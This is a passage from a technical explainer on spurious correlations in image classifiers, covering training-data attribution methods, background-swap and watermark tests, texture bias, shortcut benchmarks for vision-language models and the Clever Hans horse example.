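Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, but adding a single hidden layer of standard non-linear units produced it. The worked example is linear, so its bias comes entirely from the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed this case for realistic numbers of features and noisy labels. They measured reliance on the background by replacing the object with an unrelated one, for example a boat with a truck, and checking whether the output still followed the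 original label. The expected reliance is zero with no penalty and enough data, but generally nonzero with a penalty.

Bombari and Mondelli also proved that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still increasing. A practitioner who tunes the penalty for test performance will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the background. Leaving out the penalty may not prevent this, since they showed that a simple model with far more parameters than necessary behaves like a linear model with a penalty.

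The order in which a network learns features also matters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the true label depends on whether two inputs agree, while a simpler feature is only correlated with the label. The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, learns the simpler feature first. An amount of data that would be enough to learn the true rule without the simpler feature present is then no longer enough.

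Availability and predictivity are also harder to separate in practice than in artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied a shortcut's correlation with the true label and found that the shortcut's availability rose with the correlation. A background that appears in nearly every image of a class would then be both more predictive and more available than one that appears in most of them.

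### Antelopes beside other animals

Yeh and colleagues applied their method to Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs with one label each. They further trained a ResNet-50 on these photographs until it classified more than 90 per cent of the test images correctly. Since an existing network may not meet the conditions of the theorem, they then refitted the ResNet's last layer with a penalty, using the original network's outputs as targets instead of the labels. With these targets, an image's remaining error is the gap between the original and refitted networks' probabilities.

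The network misclassified 15 of the 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most strongly inhibited the antelope score. All four showed antelopes alongside other animals and were labelled as the other animals, such as zebra or elephant.

The sum shows how such images can weaken the antelope neuron's response to antelopes. A photograph of an elephant with a small antelope beside it has antelope features in its list. Because the photograph is labelled "elephant", training subtracts a multiple of the whole list, including those features, from the antelope neuron's weights. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear with large objects. They suggested removing such photographs or training the network with several labels per image.

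They also noticed that the network predicted "deer" for one of the four training images, so they expected the same confusion elsewhere in the training set. The network misclassified only 8 of the 863 training images of antelopes, but it classified 6 of those 8 as deer.

This plausibly explains why the antelope score was too low, but not why "deer" scored higher than "zebra" or "elephant", the labels that the four images promoted. The obvious guess is that deer look more like antelopes, so a small reduction in the antelope score would often be enough to put "deer" ahead. It is also unclear whether the four images caused the errors. Testing this would require correcting their labels, retraining the network and counting the errors again. Yeh and colleagues only suggested relabelling and cleaning.

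### Checks on CIFAR-10 and later criticism

Yeh and colleagues tested the method more systematically on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first added up the representer values for each image and compared the resulting class probabilities with those of the original network, a VGG-16. The correlation was almost 1 for both training and test images.

This shows that the refitted layer closely matched the original and that the sum reproduced its outputs, but not that the sum gives each training image the right share. There are more training images than penultimate features here, so infinitely many sets of multipliers produce exactly the same weights. The representer formula uses the set given by the remaining errors.

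In another experiment, Yeh and colleagues tested whether the multipliers could help find mislabelled images. They swapped the labels of 40 per cent of the photographs of cars and horses, which reduced a simple classifier's test accuracy to 55 per cent. A simulated inspector then checked the training images in order of multiplier size and corrected any wrong labels. This found about as many errors as influence functions, an older way of estimating the effect of a training image, and retraining on the corrected data gave higher accuracy. Both methods did better than checking images at random.

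The method was also much faster than influence functions. After a single refit that took about 7 seconds, it scored all the training images for one test image in 0.1 seconds, while influence functions took 267 seconds on average. For more than 300 of 1,000 test images, influence functions gave every training image a value of exactly zero and so provided no explanation.

*Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) reported more serious problems, also on CIFAR-10. Representer values ranked the same three training images highest, in the same order, for four different test images that the network assigned to the same class. Penultimate features differ so little within a class that the training images' own errors and features almost determine the ranking. The explanation therefore describes the class but gives little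 information about the individual image.

Their finding weakens the antelope case. It is less striking that 12 misclassified antelopes share four inhibitory images if most antelopes would share them, including those the network classified correctly. The four images may well lower the antelope score in general, but the shared list is poor evidence that they caused these 12 mistakes.

Sui and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty between 0.00001 and 0.1 and found that this changed the top training images for a single test image. Since the method analyses a refitted last layer, they questioned whether the explanation applies to the original network. Their alternative stays close to the original weights and uses second derivatives of the error, which makes images with large errors dominate less. It produced different explanations for different images and found slightly more mislabelled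 images in the test with cars and horses.

Other objections concern the method's restriction to the last layer. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the last layer has rarely reached a stationary point when training ends, so the method is likely to be inaccurate without refitting. The survey also describes experiments in which attackers planted misleading training images. Some attacks were clearly visible in the last layer, but others only in the first.

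Yeh and other colleagues later criticised the choice of the last layer as well, in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022). That paper argues that different examples share so much of their representation in the last layer that their effects largely cancel, making the examples hard to tell apart. The scene weight above has a mild form of this problem, since its contributions of 1.78 and −1.25 sum to only 0.53. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes the argument and proves that including weights with strong cancellation can improve influence estimates. Both papers tested language models, so neither shows which layer is best for image classifiers.

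### DualXDA, with fewer images and two heatmaps

With the logarithmic error, no training image has a remaining error of exactly zero, so every image contributes to every class. A ranking of tens of thousands of small contributions is hard to interpret. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu et al., 2025) shortens the ranking by changing the error. The part of the method that scores training images is now called DualDA, but an earlier version of the paper called it DualView.

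DualDA leaves the penultimate features alone and replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, an older kind of linear classifier. The substitute tries to make the score of the correct class exceed every other score by at least 1. An image that meets this target adds nothing to the error, so its multiplier is usually zero. The weights of each class are again a sum of training features, but only images near or beyond the margin, known as support vectors, take part:

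w_k = Σ_i λ_ik f(x_i)

Here λ_ik is the multiplier of image i for class k, not the strength of a penalty. As with representer values, training image i contributes λ_ik f(x_i) · f(x) to the score of a new image x for class k. These contributions add up to the output of the substitute, which only approximates the original network, though the two were very similar in the reported comparisons.

A setting called C controls how many images contribute to the sum. In a test on a newer edition of Animals with Attributes, with C = 0.1, all of the contributions came from a thousandth of the training images. When Yolcu and colleagues instead discarded the smaller representer values, keeping only as many images as DualDA used, the shortened sum soon stopped resembling the original network.

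Yolcu and colleagues compared DualDA with eight other methods on three image collections. One test measured how well each method identified the training images responsible for a shortcut. On the animal photographs, DualDA had a perfect score, representer values scored 0.2 and the other methods failed almost completely. But DualDA's results are reported at the best value of C for each test, and that value varied. Keeping many images worked better for finding shortcuts. They think this is because the task is to find every photograph with the correlation, and a very short list leaves most of them out. In the worked example, the scene came from typical images, which are the kind a support vector machine can drop.

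A list of influential training images also does not show which parts of them matter. A training image of a wolf in a forest could raise a wolf score because of the wolf or because of the forest. Yeh and colleagues had already split the heatmap of a test image into one part per training image. For a photograph of a zebra, the part from a training image with a clearly visible face concentrated on the zebra's face, while the parts from less clear images gave more weight to the background.

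The second half of DualXDA, called XDA, produces one heatmap for the test image and one for the training image. To make each heatmap, it takes the training image's contribution to the test image and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons at each step until it reaches the pixels. Together, the heatmaps show which regions of the two images the network treated as similar.

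Yolcu and colleagues demonstrate this with a photograph that a VGG-16 correctly classified as a wolf. An ordinary heatmap showed that the ears, the fur and parts of the background supported the decision, while the eyes and snout unexpectedly counted against it. The training images that most reduced the wolf score all showed foxes, and the paired heatmaps highlighted the eyes and snouts of both animals. The network had apparently learned to associate this kind of face more with foxes. The images that most raised the score showed wolves in grass or among leaves.

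They tested the heatmaps by erasing part of a handwritten "2". According to the heatmaps, three of its five most influential training images mattered partly because of the arc at the top, and the other two did not. When the researchers erased the arc, the contributions of the three fell by about 67 per cent on average and those of the other two by about 51 per cent. When they erased the base instead, the contributions of the three fell by about 60 per cent and those of the other two by about 70 per cent. The differences are in the predicted direction, but they are modest and come from one handwritten digit.

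### Gorillas and their infants

The same sum works for any linear classifier on top of a network's activations, including one that is not an output neuron. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, September 2026) used it on a model that recognises individual gorillas. The model has no class neurons. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists for the same gorilla closer together and those for different gorillas further apart. The training labels did not include the animals' sex.

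The data were 45,232 images of wild western lowland gorillas. Nolting and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the animal's sex from the activations at each layer. The classifier's weights define a direction in the activations, which plays the role of an output neuron's weights. On gorillas that neither the model nor the classifier had seen in training, the direction reached an AUROC of up to 0.91, meaning that a random image of a male scored higher than a random image of a female about 91 per cent of the time.

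The model also uses this direction when it compares gorillas. The researchers shifted the activations of a photograph towards the opposite sex and checked which other gorillas the model then ranked as most similar. In 24 per cent of cases, the match changed from an animal of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Shifts of the same size in random directions did this in less than 4 per cent of cases.

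Young adult males, known as blackbacks, were four times as common among the training images that contributed most to the direction as in the training set overall. They can be difficult to distinguish from adult females, so their images lie close to the boundary between the sexes. Like the exceptions in the worked example, these images have large multipliers because they are hard to classify.

No single gorilla was essential, though. The researchers removed all images of one gorilla, retrained the linear classifier, and repeated this for every gorilla in the training set. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.016, and removing some of the gorillas that contributed most would have improved it. A gorilla's large share of the sum is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing its images. The researchers did not retrain the underlying model, so the experiment does not measure what each gorilla's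 images had contributed to the features.

DualXDA heatmaps for the sex direction mostly highlighted faces and anatomical regions that differ between the sexes, but in photographs of a female nursing an infant, they often highlighted the infant too. Nolting and colleagues call this a potential shortcut. A nursing infant is strong evidence that the adult is female, but a classifier that relied on infants could mistake a male near one for a female. Testing this would require photographs with the infant covered, or photographs of males with infants nearby.

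Nolting and colleagues found that the heatmaps on a given test image looked much the same whichever training image they came from, because the model's activations are very similar for all gorillas. Heatmaps from several training images that highlight the same infant are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

In a smaller test with polar bears, the researchers knew about a possible shortcut in advance. The 13 bears lived in different zoos, two of which had only females, so a classifier could learn to predict sex from the enclosure. To rule this out, they tested the direction on a zoo left out of training. The AUROC was 1.0, but that zoo had only two bears.

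## Photographs with the background swapped or a watermark added

The most direct way to test whether an infant raises a "female" score, or an arm a "dumbbell" score, is to change that part of the photograph and leave the rest alone. Researchers have done this on a large scale with backgrounds, surface textures and watermarks. Most of them measure accuracy, so they detect a change in the class scores only if a different class then scores highest. Editing also produces pictures unlike any photograph, and some of the errors come from the editing itself.

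### Nine classes with their backgrounds exchanged

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test photographs per class. Every photograph has a bounding box, a rectangle that annotators drew around the object.

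Xiao and colleagues then made seven edited versions. In two, they removed the whole rectangle and either left it black or filled it with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. For the other five, they used an algorithm called GrabCut to trace the object's outline, then blacked out only the object, blacked out everything else, or pasted the object onto a background from another photograph.

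The table gives the percentage accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks on each version. One was trained on the unedited ImageNet-9 photographs and the other on a set about four times as large. Random guessing would give 11 per cent.

| Test picture | ImageNet-9 training | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited photograph | 86.0 | 96.3 |
| Object on black | 63.2 | 84.1 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 73.8 | 89.9 |
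| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6 | 75.6 |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Background, object's outline black | 42.2 | 55.8 |
| Background, rectangle black | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| Background, rectangle filled in | 40.5 | 43.6 |

Both networks classified about four in ten photographs correctly from the filled-in background alone. Replacing a background from the object's own class with one from a random class lowered accuracy by 20 points for one network and 14 for the other. A ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes depended less on backgrounds. Its accuracy fell by 6 points, from 82.3 to 76.3 per cent, and it classified 17.8 per cent of the filled-in backgrounds correctly. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the finer classes or the greater number of images explained this, but varying each separately made little difference.

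They also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5 per cent of the objects they found at least one that made the classifier choose the background's class. The most effective insect background made the classifier label 52 per cent of all non-insect objects "insect". The 87.5 per cent is a worst case over many attempts, so it does not predict how often a classifier will fail on ordinary photographs, but it shows that a background can influence the classifier more than a clearly visible object does. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as the semantic distance between object and background grows.

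### Rough edges and black rectangles

Pasting an object onto a new background from its own class lowered the accuracy of the network trained on ImageNet-9 from 86.0 to 73.8 per cent, even though the kind of background stayed the same. Cutting out objects with GrabCut leaves rough edges and sometimes a fringe of the old background, and the network had never seen such pictures. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare pasted pictures only with other pasted pictures. By this measure, a random background lowers accuracy by 20 points, from 73.8 to 53.6 per cent. Measured from the unedited photographs, the drop would have been 32 points, with more than a third of it due to the editing.

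Removing an object can also leave information about it behind. A black rectangle in its place shows how large the object was. A network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23 per cent of the background-only pictures correctly, apparently from the size of the removed area. A black silhouette also shows the object's shape. The network with the larger training set scored 55.8 per cent with the silhouette and 34.0 per cent with the rectangle, so it had learned to use shape.

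An image generator could fill the gap more convincingly, but Xiao and colleagues didn't use one because it would add correlations of its own. For example, a generator trained on photographs of insects on flowers might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) avoids the problem by using pictures assembled from layers, so the background behind each object is already available. No blank is perfectly neutral either. *How Far Is Too Far?* uses three as controls: black, white, and random noise with the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of natural images.

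### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Researchers have also tested classifiers on images in which an object's texture conflicts with its shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made such images with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. A ResNet-50, which is a convolutional neural network (CNN), assigned a probability of 64 per cent to "Indian elephant" for a picture of a cat with elephant skin.

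They made 1,280 such pictures from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories, using only source images that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, ResNet-50 22.1 per cent and VGG-16 17.2 per cent. The share of shape answers rose to 81 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label.

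An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so a classifier that relies on it is not using a spurious feature as Neuhaus and colleagues define one. However, the repainting in the 2018 test covers the whole picture, including the background. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture therefore fills a much larger area than the shape, which matters for a network that averages its features over all positions. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from only the background makes ordinary networks appear more shape-biased, by about as much as training on repainted images does. The 2018 test therefore partly measured sensitivity to backgrounds.

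Instead of putting two kinds of information in conflict, Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a classifier kept. A ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83 per cent when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28 per cent with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of objects. People kept 76 per cent with the 6 × 6 grid. They conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. Shuffling also creates dozens of artificial edges, which may disturb a network more than a person, so the 28 per cent could overstate this dependence. The same architecture kept 62 per cent instead of 28 when trained with a modern recipe.

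*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with the original score. It is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. The test also ignores every answer outside the 16 categories. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the ImageNet classes, convolutional networks recognised the shape in only 4 per cent of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21 per cent, so they recognised neither in most pictures.

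Their replacement uses separate pictures for shape and texture, 6,000 in total, from 20 classes that people recognise easily by one or the other. A network scores 1 if the correct class ranks first among all classes, 1/2 if it ranks second, and 1/100 if it ranks hundredth. Texture accounts for 0.49 of a ResNet-50's combined score on this test, compared with 0.77 on the old one, so the network relies on shape and texture almost equally. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of larger models trained on much broader data, rely more on shape. Language may contribute to this reliance. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that small classifiers trained with guidance from text relied more on shape than ordinary ones, although that comparison again used conflict pictures.

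The claim that ImageNet classifiers recognise textures and ignore shapes is therefore no longer fair, even for the ResNet-50 that made it famous. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate versions of ResNet-50 used both texture and shape more.

### Chinese characters on photographs of cartons

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed a spurious correlation in ImageNet's "carton" class. Many of its training photographs have a Chinese watermark across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the class's validation photographs has one, and a ResNet-50 classified only 48 per cent of them correctly, compared with 76 per cent across all classes.

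To measure the effect, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W by laying a transparent watermark over the centre of every validation photograph. The watermark is the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times. Its text differs from that of the training watermarks because the classifiers respond to the presence of such characters rather than their meaning. On the marked photographs, the ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. It misclassified a goldfish and a pencil sharpener as cartons.

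The table shows some of the tested models. MAE learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images before it learns the classes. SEER and SWAG first train on images from social media. CLIP has no output neurons trained on ImageNet, so its representation of a phrase containing the class name takes the place of an output neuron's weights. A vision transformer is a network that cuts the image into patches and lets all the patches exchange information with each other.

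| Model | Training images | Accuracy without watermark (%) | Overall loss (points) | Gain on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | 26.7 | 40 |
| RegNet | ImageNet | 80.8 | 14.1 | 32 |
| SEER, same architecture | 1 billion, then ImageNet | 83.3 | 6.5 | 18 |
| Vision transformer, large | ImageNet | 79.6 | 6.2 | 34 |
| MAE, huge transformer | ImageNet | 86.9 | 3.5 | 30 |
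| SWAG, huge transformer | 3.6 billion, then ImageNet | 88.5 | 3.1 | 18 |
| CLIP, large transformer | OpenAI's web images | 76.5 | 4.4 | 12 |
| CLIP, huge transformer | 2 billion web images | 77.9 | 3.6 | 16 |

The last two columns show that large transformers lose little accuracy overall, even when trained only on ImageNet, but the watermark still helps them greatly with cartons. Broader training data roughly halves the gain on cartons. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton photographs in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, so a larger dataset may contain the same correlation. The evidence for CLIP is thin, however, because each class has only 50 validation photographs, and a gain of 12 points amounts to six pictures. For the version trained on OpenAI's images, the average probability of "carton" on those 50 pictures rose by less than 2 points.

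Most of the errors the watermark causes must involve classes other than "carton". In the ResNet-50, the watermark raised the average probability of "carton" by 7.6 points, while accuracy fell by 26.7 points. In the CLIP models, that probability rose by no more than 0.03 points. Some errors may occur because the characters cover part of the object.

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, measured the class scores themselves. They took 998 ImageNet photographs and added seven random characters in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script, or seven random numerals, to a copy of each. For every output neuron in 20 networks, they calculated how reliably its score separated the marked copies from the originals, using the same AUROC measure as in the gorilla study.

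Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than the other scripts, so text covering part of the picture does not explain the effect. The neurons that responded most to Latin letters belonged to classes whose images do contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Those that responded to Chinese characters included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton". Chinese characters also reliably lowered the scores of some other classes. In GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 output neurons were sensitive to Chinese characters.

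Many penultimate features also responded to the characters, so the correlation can pass to new tasks. Engineers often keep a network's ImageNet features and train only new output neurons. When Bykov and colleagues did this with a DenseNet-161 for a different image collection, the new neurons also responded to Chinese characters. Discarding the most sensitive 0.5 per cent of the features greatly reduced the problem, and they could discard up to 10 per cent without a significant loss of accuracy.

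### Fixing one shortcut and strengthening another

If a network can no longer use one easy cue, it may rely on another instead. Li and colleagues studied this with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that a network must sort into city cars, such as hatchbacks, and country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background matches the type of car 95 per cent of the time, and so does a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

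A ResNet-50 with ordinary training reached 97.6 per cent accuracy on pictures with the usual mix of cues. Accuracy was 15 points lower when only the background was of the wrong type, 11 points lower when only the second object was, and 69 points lower when both were. Each cue compensated for the loss of the other, so tests that change one thing at a time can badly underestimate how much a classifier relies on context.

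Li and colleagues then applied methods designed to remove a known shortcut. Resampling the training pictures so that the background no longer predicted the type of car eliminated the loss of accuracy from a wrong background, but raised the loss from a wrong second object to 36 points. Resampling by the second object instead raised the loss from a wrong background to 60 points. This happened because the remaining cue still matched the label 95 per cent of the time and was easier to learn than the car's body. Resampling by both cues avoided reducing one loss at the expense of the other, but left so few pictures that the network's ordinary accuracy fell to 71 per cent.

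The same pattern is weaker on ImageNet. When Li and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50's output neurons on repainted images to reduce its reliance on texture, the watermark's gain on cartons grew from 30 to 36 percentage points. They attribute this to the repainting, which can make the watermark more conspicuous. However, the increase amounts to only three of the 50 test photographs.

Broader training data can have a similar side effect. One SWAG transformer, with new output neurons on top of unchanged features, lost 10.4 points when objects were given random backgrounds, compared with 5.4 for the same architecture trained only on ImageNet. After further training of the whole network, the SWAG transformer lost 4.4. The last stage of training therefore affected the classifier's dependence on backgrounds as much as the larger dataset did.

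Li and colleagues propose giving the network several sets of output neurons on the same penultimate features. Each set trains on one kind of edited picture, and an additional classifier decides how much weight each set gets for a new image. This reduced the gain on cartons to 10 points and the effect of random backgrounds from 5.2 to 3.8 points. The method works only for shortcuts that someone has already identified. Combinations of shortcuts also do not always follow the whac-a-mole pattern, in which removing one shortcut strengthens another. In *MiMu* (2025), networks trained with a strong and a weak shortcut together often performed between the networks trained with one of them. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a theory of when that pattern occurs, and that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data.

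### Taking patches out of a vision transformer

When an experimenter covers part of a picture, the classifier may respond to the cover, even if its colour is well chosen. Researchers call this missingness bias. An experimenter can avoid it by using a vision transformer, which turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers called a token. The network can process any number of tokens, so the experimenter can leave one out without putting anything in its place.

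Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, looked for reliance on context. Their transformers divide an image into 196 patches and represent each as a token. They removed one token at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. Their index is the largest fall from a patch outside the object's bounding box divided by the largest fall from a patch inside it. If removing the most important patch inside the box lowers the probability by 10 points and removing the most important patch outside lowers it by 5, the index is 0.5. A value above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box.

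Three transformers with the same architecture all correctly classified 26,317 validation photographs. On these photographs, the average index was 0.64 for ordinary training with labels and 0.68 for MAE, but only 0.35 for DINO, which first learns without labels by training one network to match the outputs of another. The training method can therefore change how much a classifier uses the surroundings even when its answers are the same. On photographs that at least one of the three got wrong, the averages were between 0.83 and 0.94. In some photographs, the decisive patches lay on a watermark.

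A high index does not always indicate a spurious feature. The classes with the highest values included "ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar". A ping-pong ball may fill a single patch, so the players and the table provide most of the usable evidence. The box for "space bar" covers one key, and the rest of the keyboard counts as context. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the index measures reliance on whatever lies outside the box, which only approximates reliance on spurious features. The method can also miss context that is spread out. If grass fills a hundred patches, removing one leaves ninety-nine that show the same thing.

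### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and reply in text. Their last layer has a unit for each token, not for each class such as "dam" or "leopard", so the closest equivalent to a class score is the score for "Yes" after the question "Can you see a dam in this image?"

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched for photographs that make a vision-language model answer "Yes" when asked if they show an object that isn't there. For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. Augustin and colleagues used these descriptions to search a web collection of several billion images. They also gave the descriptions to an image generator and adjusted its input until the vision-language model answered "Yes" while a separate object detector found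 no such object. They then searched for real photographs that resembled the generated image. Whenever a real photograph produced a false "Yes", they retrieved 50 similar ones to check whether the error was systematic.

Across three models, this yielded more than 19,000 groups of similar pictures, about 950,000 images in total. Many of the associations are familiar, such as water cannons that made a model wrongly detect a fireboat, mountainsides a ptarmigan and sheet music a cello. Others would have been hard to guess, such as beads that made it detect a leopard. In work on image classifiers, these are called harmful spurious features. The photographs are unaltered, like those Neuhaus and colleagues collected for ImageNet classes, so pasting and masking cannot explain the associations. Many of the pictures also caused errors in seven other vision-language models.

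The total does not measure how often the models are wrong, because the search kept only failures. The detector can also miss an object that is in the picture, although Augustin and colleagues set it to discard a picture even if it found only very weak evidence of the object.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started instead from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, and asked GPT-4o which errors might result from a misleading correlation. People reviewed its suggestions and accepted 194. A typical case is a person under an umbrella in sunshine, which leads a model to answer that it is raining. For each case, Yang and colleagues generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

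All 15 models tested did worse than chance on the original 124 questions. The best scored 37.9 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for guessing. This is partly because of how the questions were selected, especially for GPT-4o, which scored 15.3 per cent on questions chosen from its own errors. The generated pictures are a fairer test. OpenAI's o3, which was not used in the selection, answered 50.0 per cent of questions correctly when the misleading feature was present and 85.5 per cent of ordinary questions from the same sources. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

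Telling GPT-4o to watch for misleading features raised its score on the original questions from 16 to 42 per cent. Yang and colleagues got a larger gain by further training a small model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on generated pictures for some of the correlations. Its accuracy on correlations it had not seen rose from 35 to 78 per cent, which suggests that a model can learn to discount misleading context in general. However, the test covered only about 25 correlations, and the model became about 14 per cent worse at ordinary questions.

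### Whether using context is a fault

That loss on ordinary questions illustrates the main argument for using context, which is that it usually points to the right answer. Xiao and colleagues note that people use backgrounds too, and may need them when an object is blurred or distorted. On roughly 35 per cent of test photographs, their classifier was right about the unedited version but wrong when the same object had a random background. The original background misled it on only 3 per cent. Some of the 35 per cent must be due to pasting, but on photographs like those in the training set, context clearly helps far more often than it harms.

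Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and a blurred animal looks twice as likely to be a cow as a camel. In the training photographs, sand is nine times as common behind camels as behind cows. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, a sandy background makes the odds 9 to 2 in favour of a camel, so "camel" is the best answer wherever sand is that much more common behind camels. On a desert farm with as many cows as camels, sand doesn't help tell them apart, and the best answer is "cow". If the picture were sharp enough to favour a cow by 100 to 1, "cow" would be the best answer in both places.

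A classifier that used context in this way would rely on it only in doubtful cases, and its mistakes would occur where the correlation had changed. The adversarial backgrounds suggest that real classifiers can misclassify even an easily visible object because of its background. Even someone who accepts context as evidence would consider this a fault, although the rough edges of pasted objects make it hard to say how large a fault it is.

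Critics are mainly concerned with how classifiers perform when conditions change. Li and colleagues mention systems for diagnosing COVID from chest X-rays, whose performance dropped sharply when researchers removed cues such as hospital tags. The tags were useful evidence in the hospitals that supplied the training images but might be useless elsewhere, and measuring accuracy only in the original hospitals would not reveal this problem.

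Giving up context may also reduce accuracy less than one would expect from the 35 per cent figure. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on objects with random backgrounds was 73.2 per cent accurate on unedited photographs, compared with 86.0 per cent for ordinary training. But a network trained on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the correct class reached only 75.0 per cent, so most of the loss came from training on pasted pictures, and less than 2 points from making the background uninformative. Accuracy on objects with random backgrounds rose from 51.4 to 71.5 per cent.

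The training photographs alone don't determine which correlations a classifier should use. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a 2022 result that two different causal explanations can fit the same training data but imply that different features will remain reliable. Choosing which correlations to use therefore requires knowing where the classifier will be used, including whether the photographs there will show cows on sand.

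## Horses recognised by a copyright notice, and the analysis of heatmaps across a dataset

Swapping a background or adding a watermark tests a feature that someone already suspects. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe one that nobody had suspected. It was in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes that had served as a benchmark for years. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a copyright notice along the bottom or in the bottom left corner, because they came from the same horse-themed image site. One classifier had learned to recognise horses by the notice. (Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. Researchers now use the name for classifiers that are right for the wrong reason.)

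The classifier was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. It describes small patches of a photograph by the directions of their edges, summarises these descriptions for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and passes the resulting numbers to one linear classifier per class. The horse score is therefore a weighted sum of features, like the score of an output neuron, but people designed the features.

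Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the Fisher-vector classifier with a neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC photographs. The two did almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it, was 80.5 per cent for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.6 per cent for the network. But the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted the corner with the copyright notice.

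Editing the pictures confirmed the difference. When the researchers removed the notice from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's score barely changed. When they pasted the notice onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The notice is a harmful spurious feature by the definition of Neuhaus and colleagues. These edits involved single pictures, but across the test set, too, the Fisher-vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with the notice than in pictures without it, and the network did not. The benchmark score could not reveal the problem because the notice was about as common in the test pictures as in the training pictures.

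The same classifier recognised boats by the water in the lower half of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues give two reasons why the network did better. The Fisher-vector classifier has different weights for different parts of the picture, so it can easily learn a mark that always appears in the same place. The network had also learned features from ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection with classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel". This second advantage comes from the network's training history, and neural networks can still learn to rely on such marks, as the watermark on cartons showed.

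### Dividing a score among the pixels

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Unlike occlusion, LRP leaves the picture alone. It divides the class score among the pixels, working backwards from the output. The amount that a neuron receives is its relevance. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_h z_hj) · R_j, where z_ij = a_i w_ij

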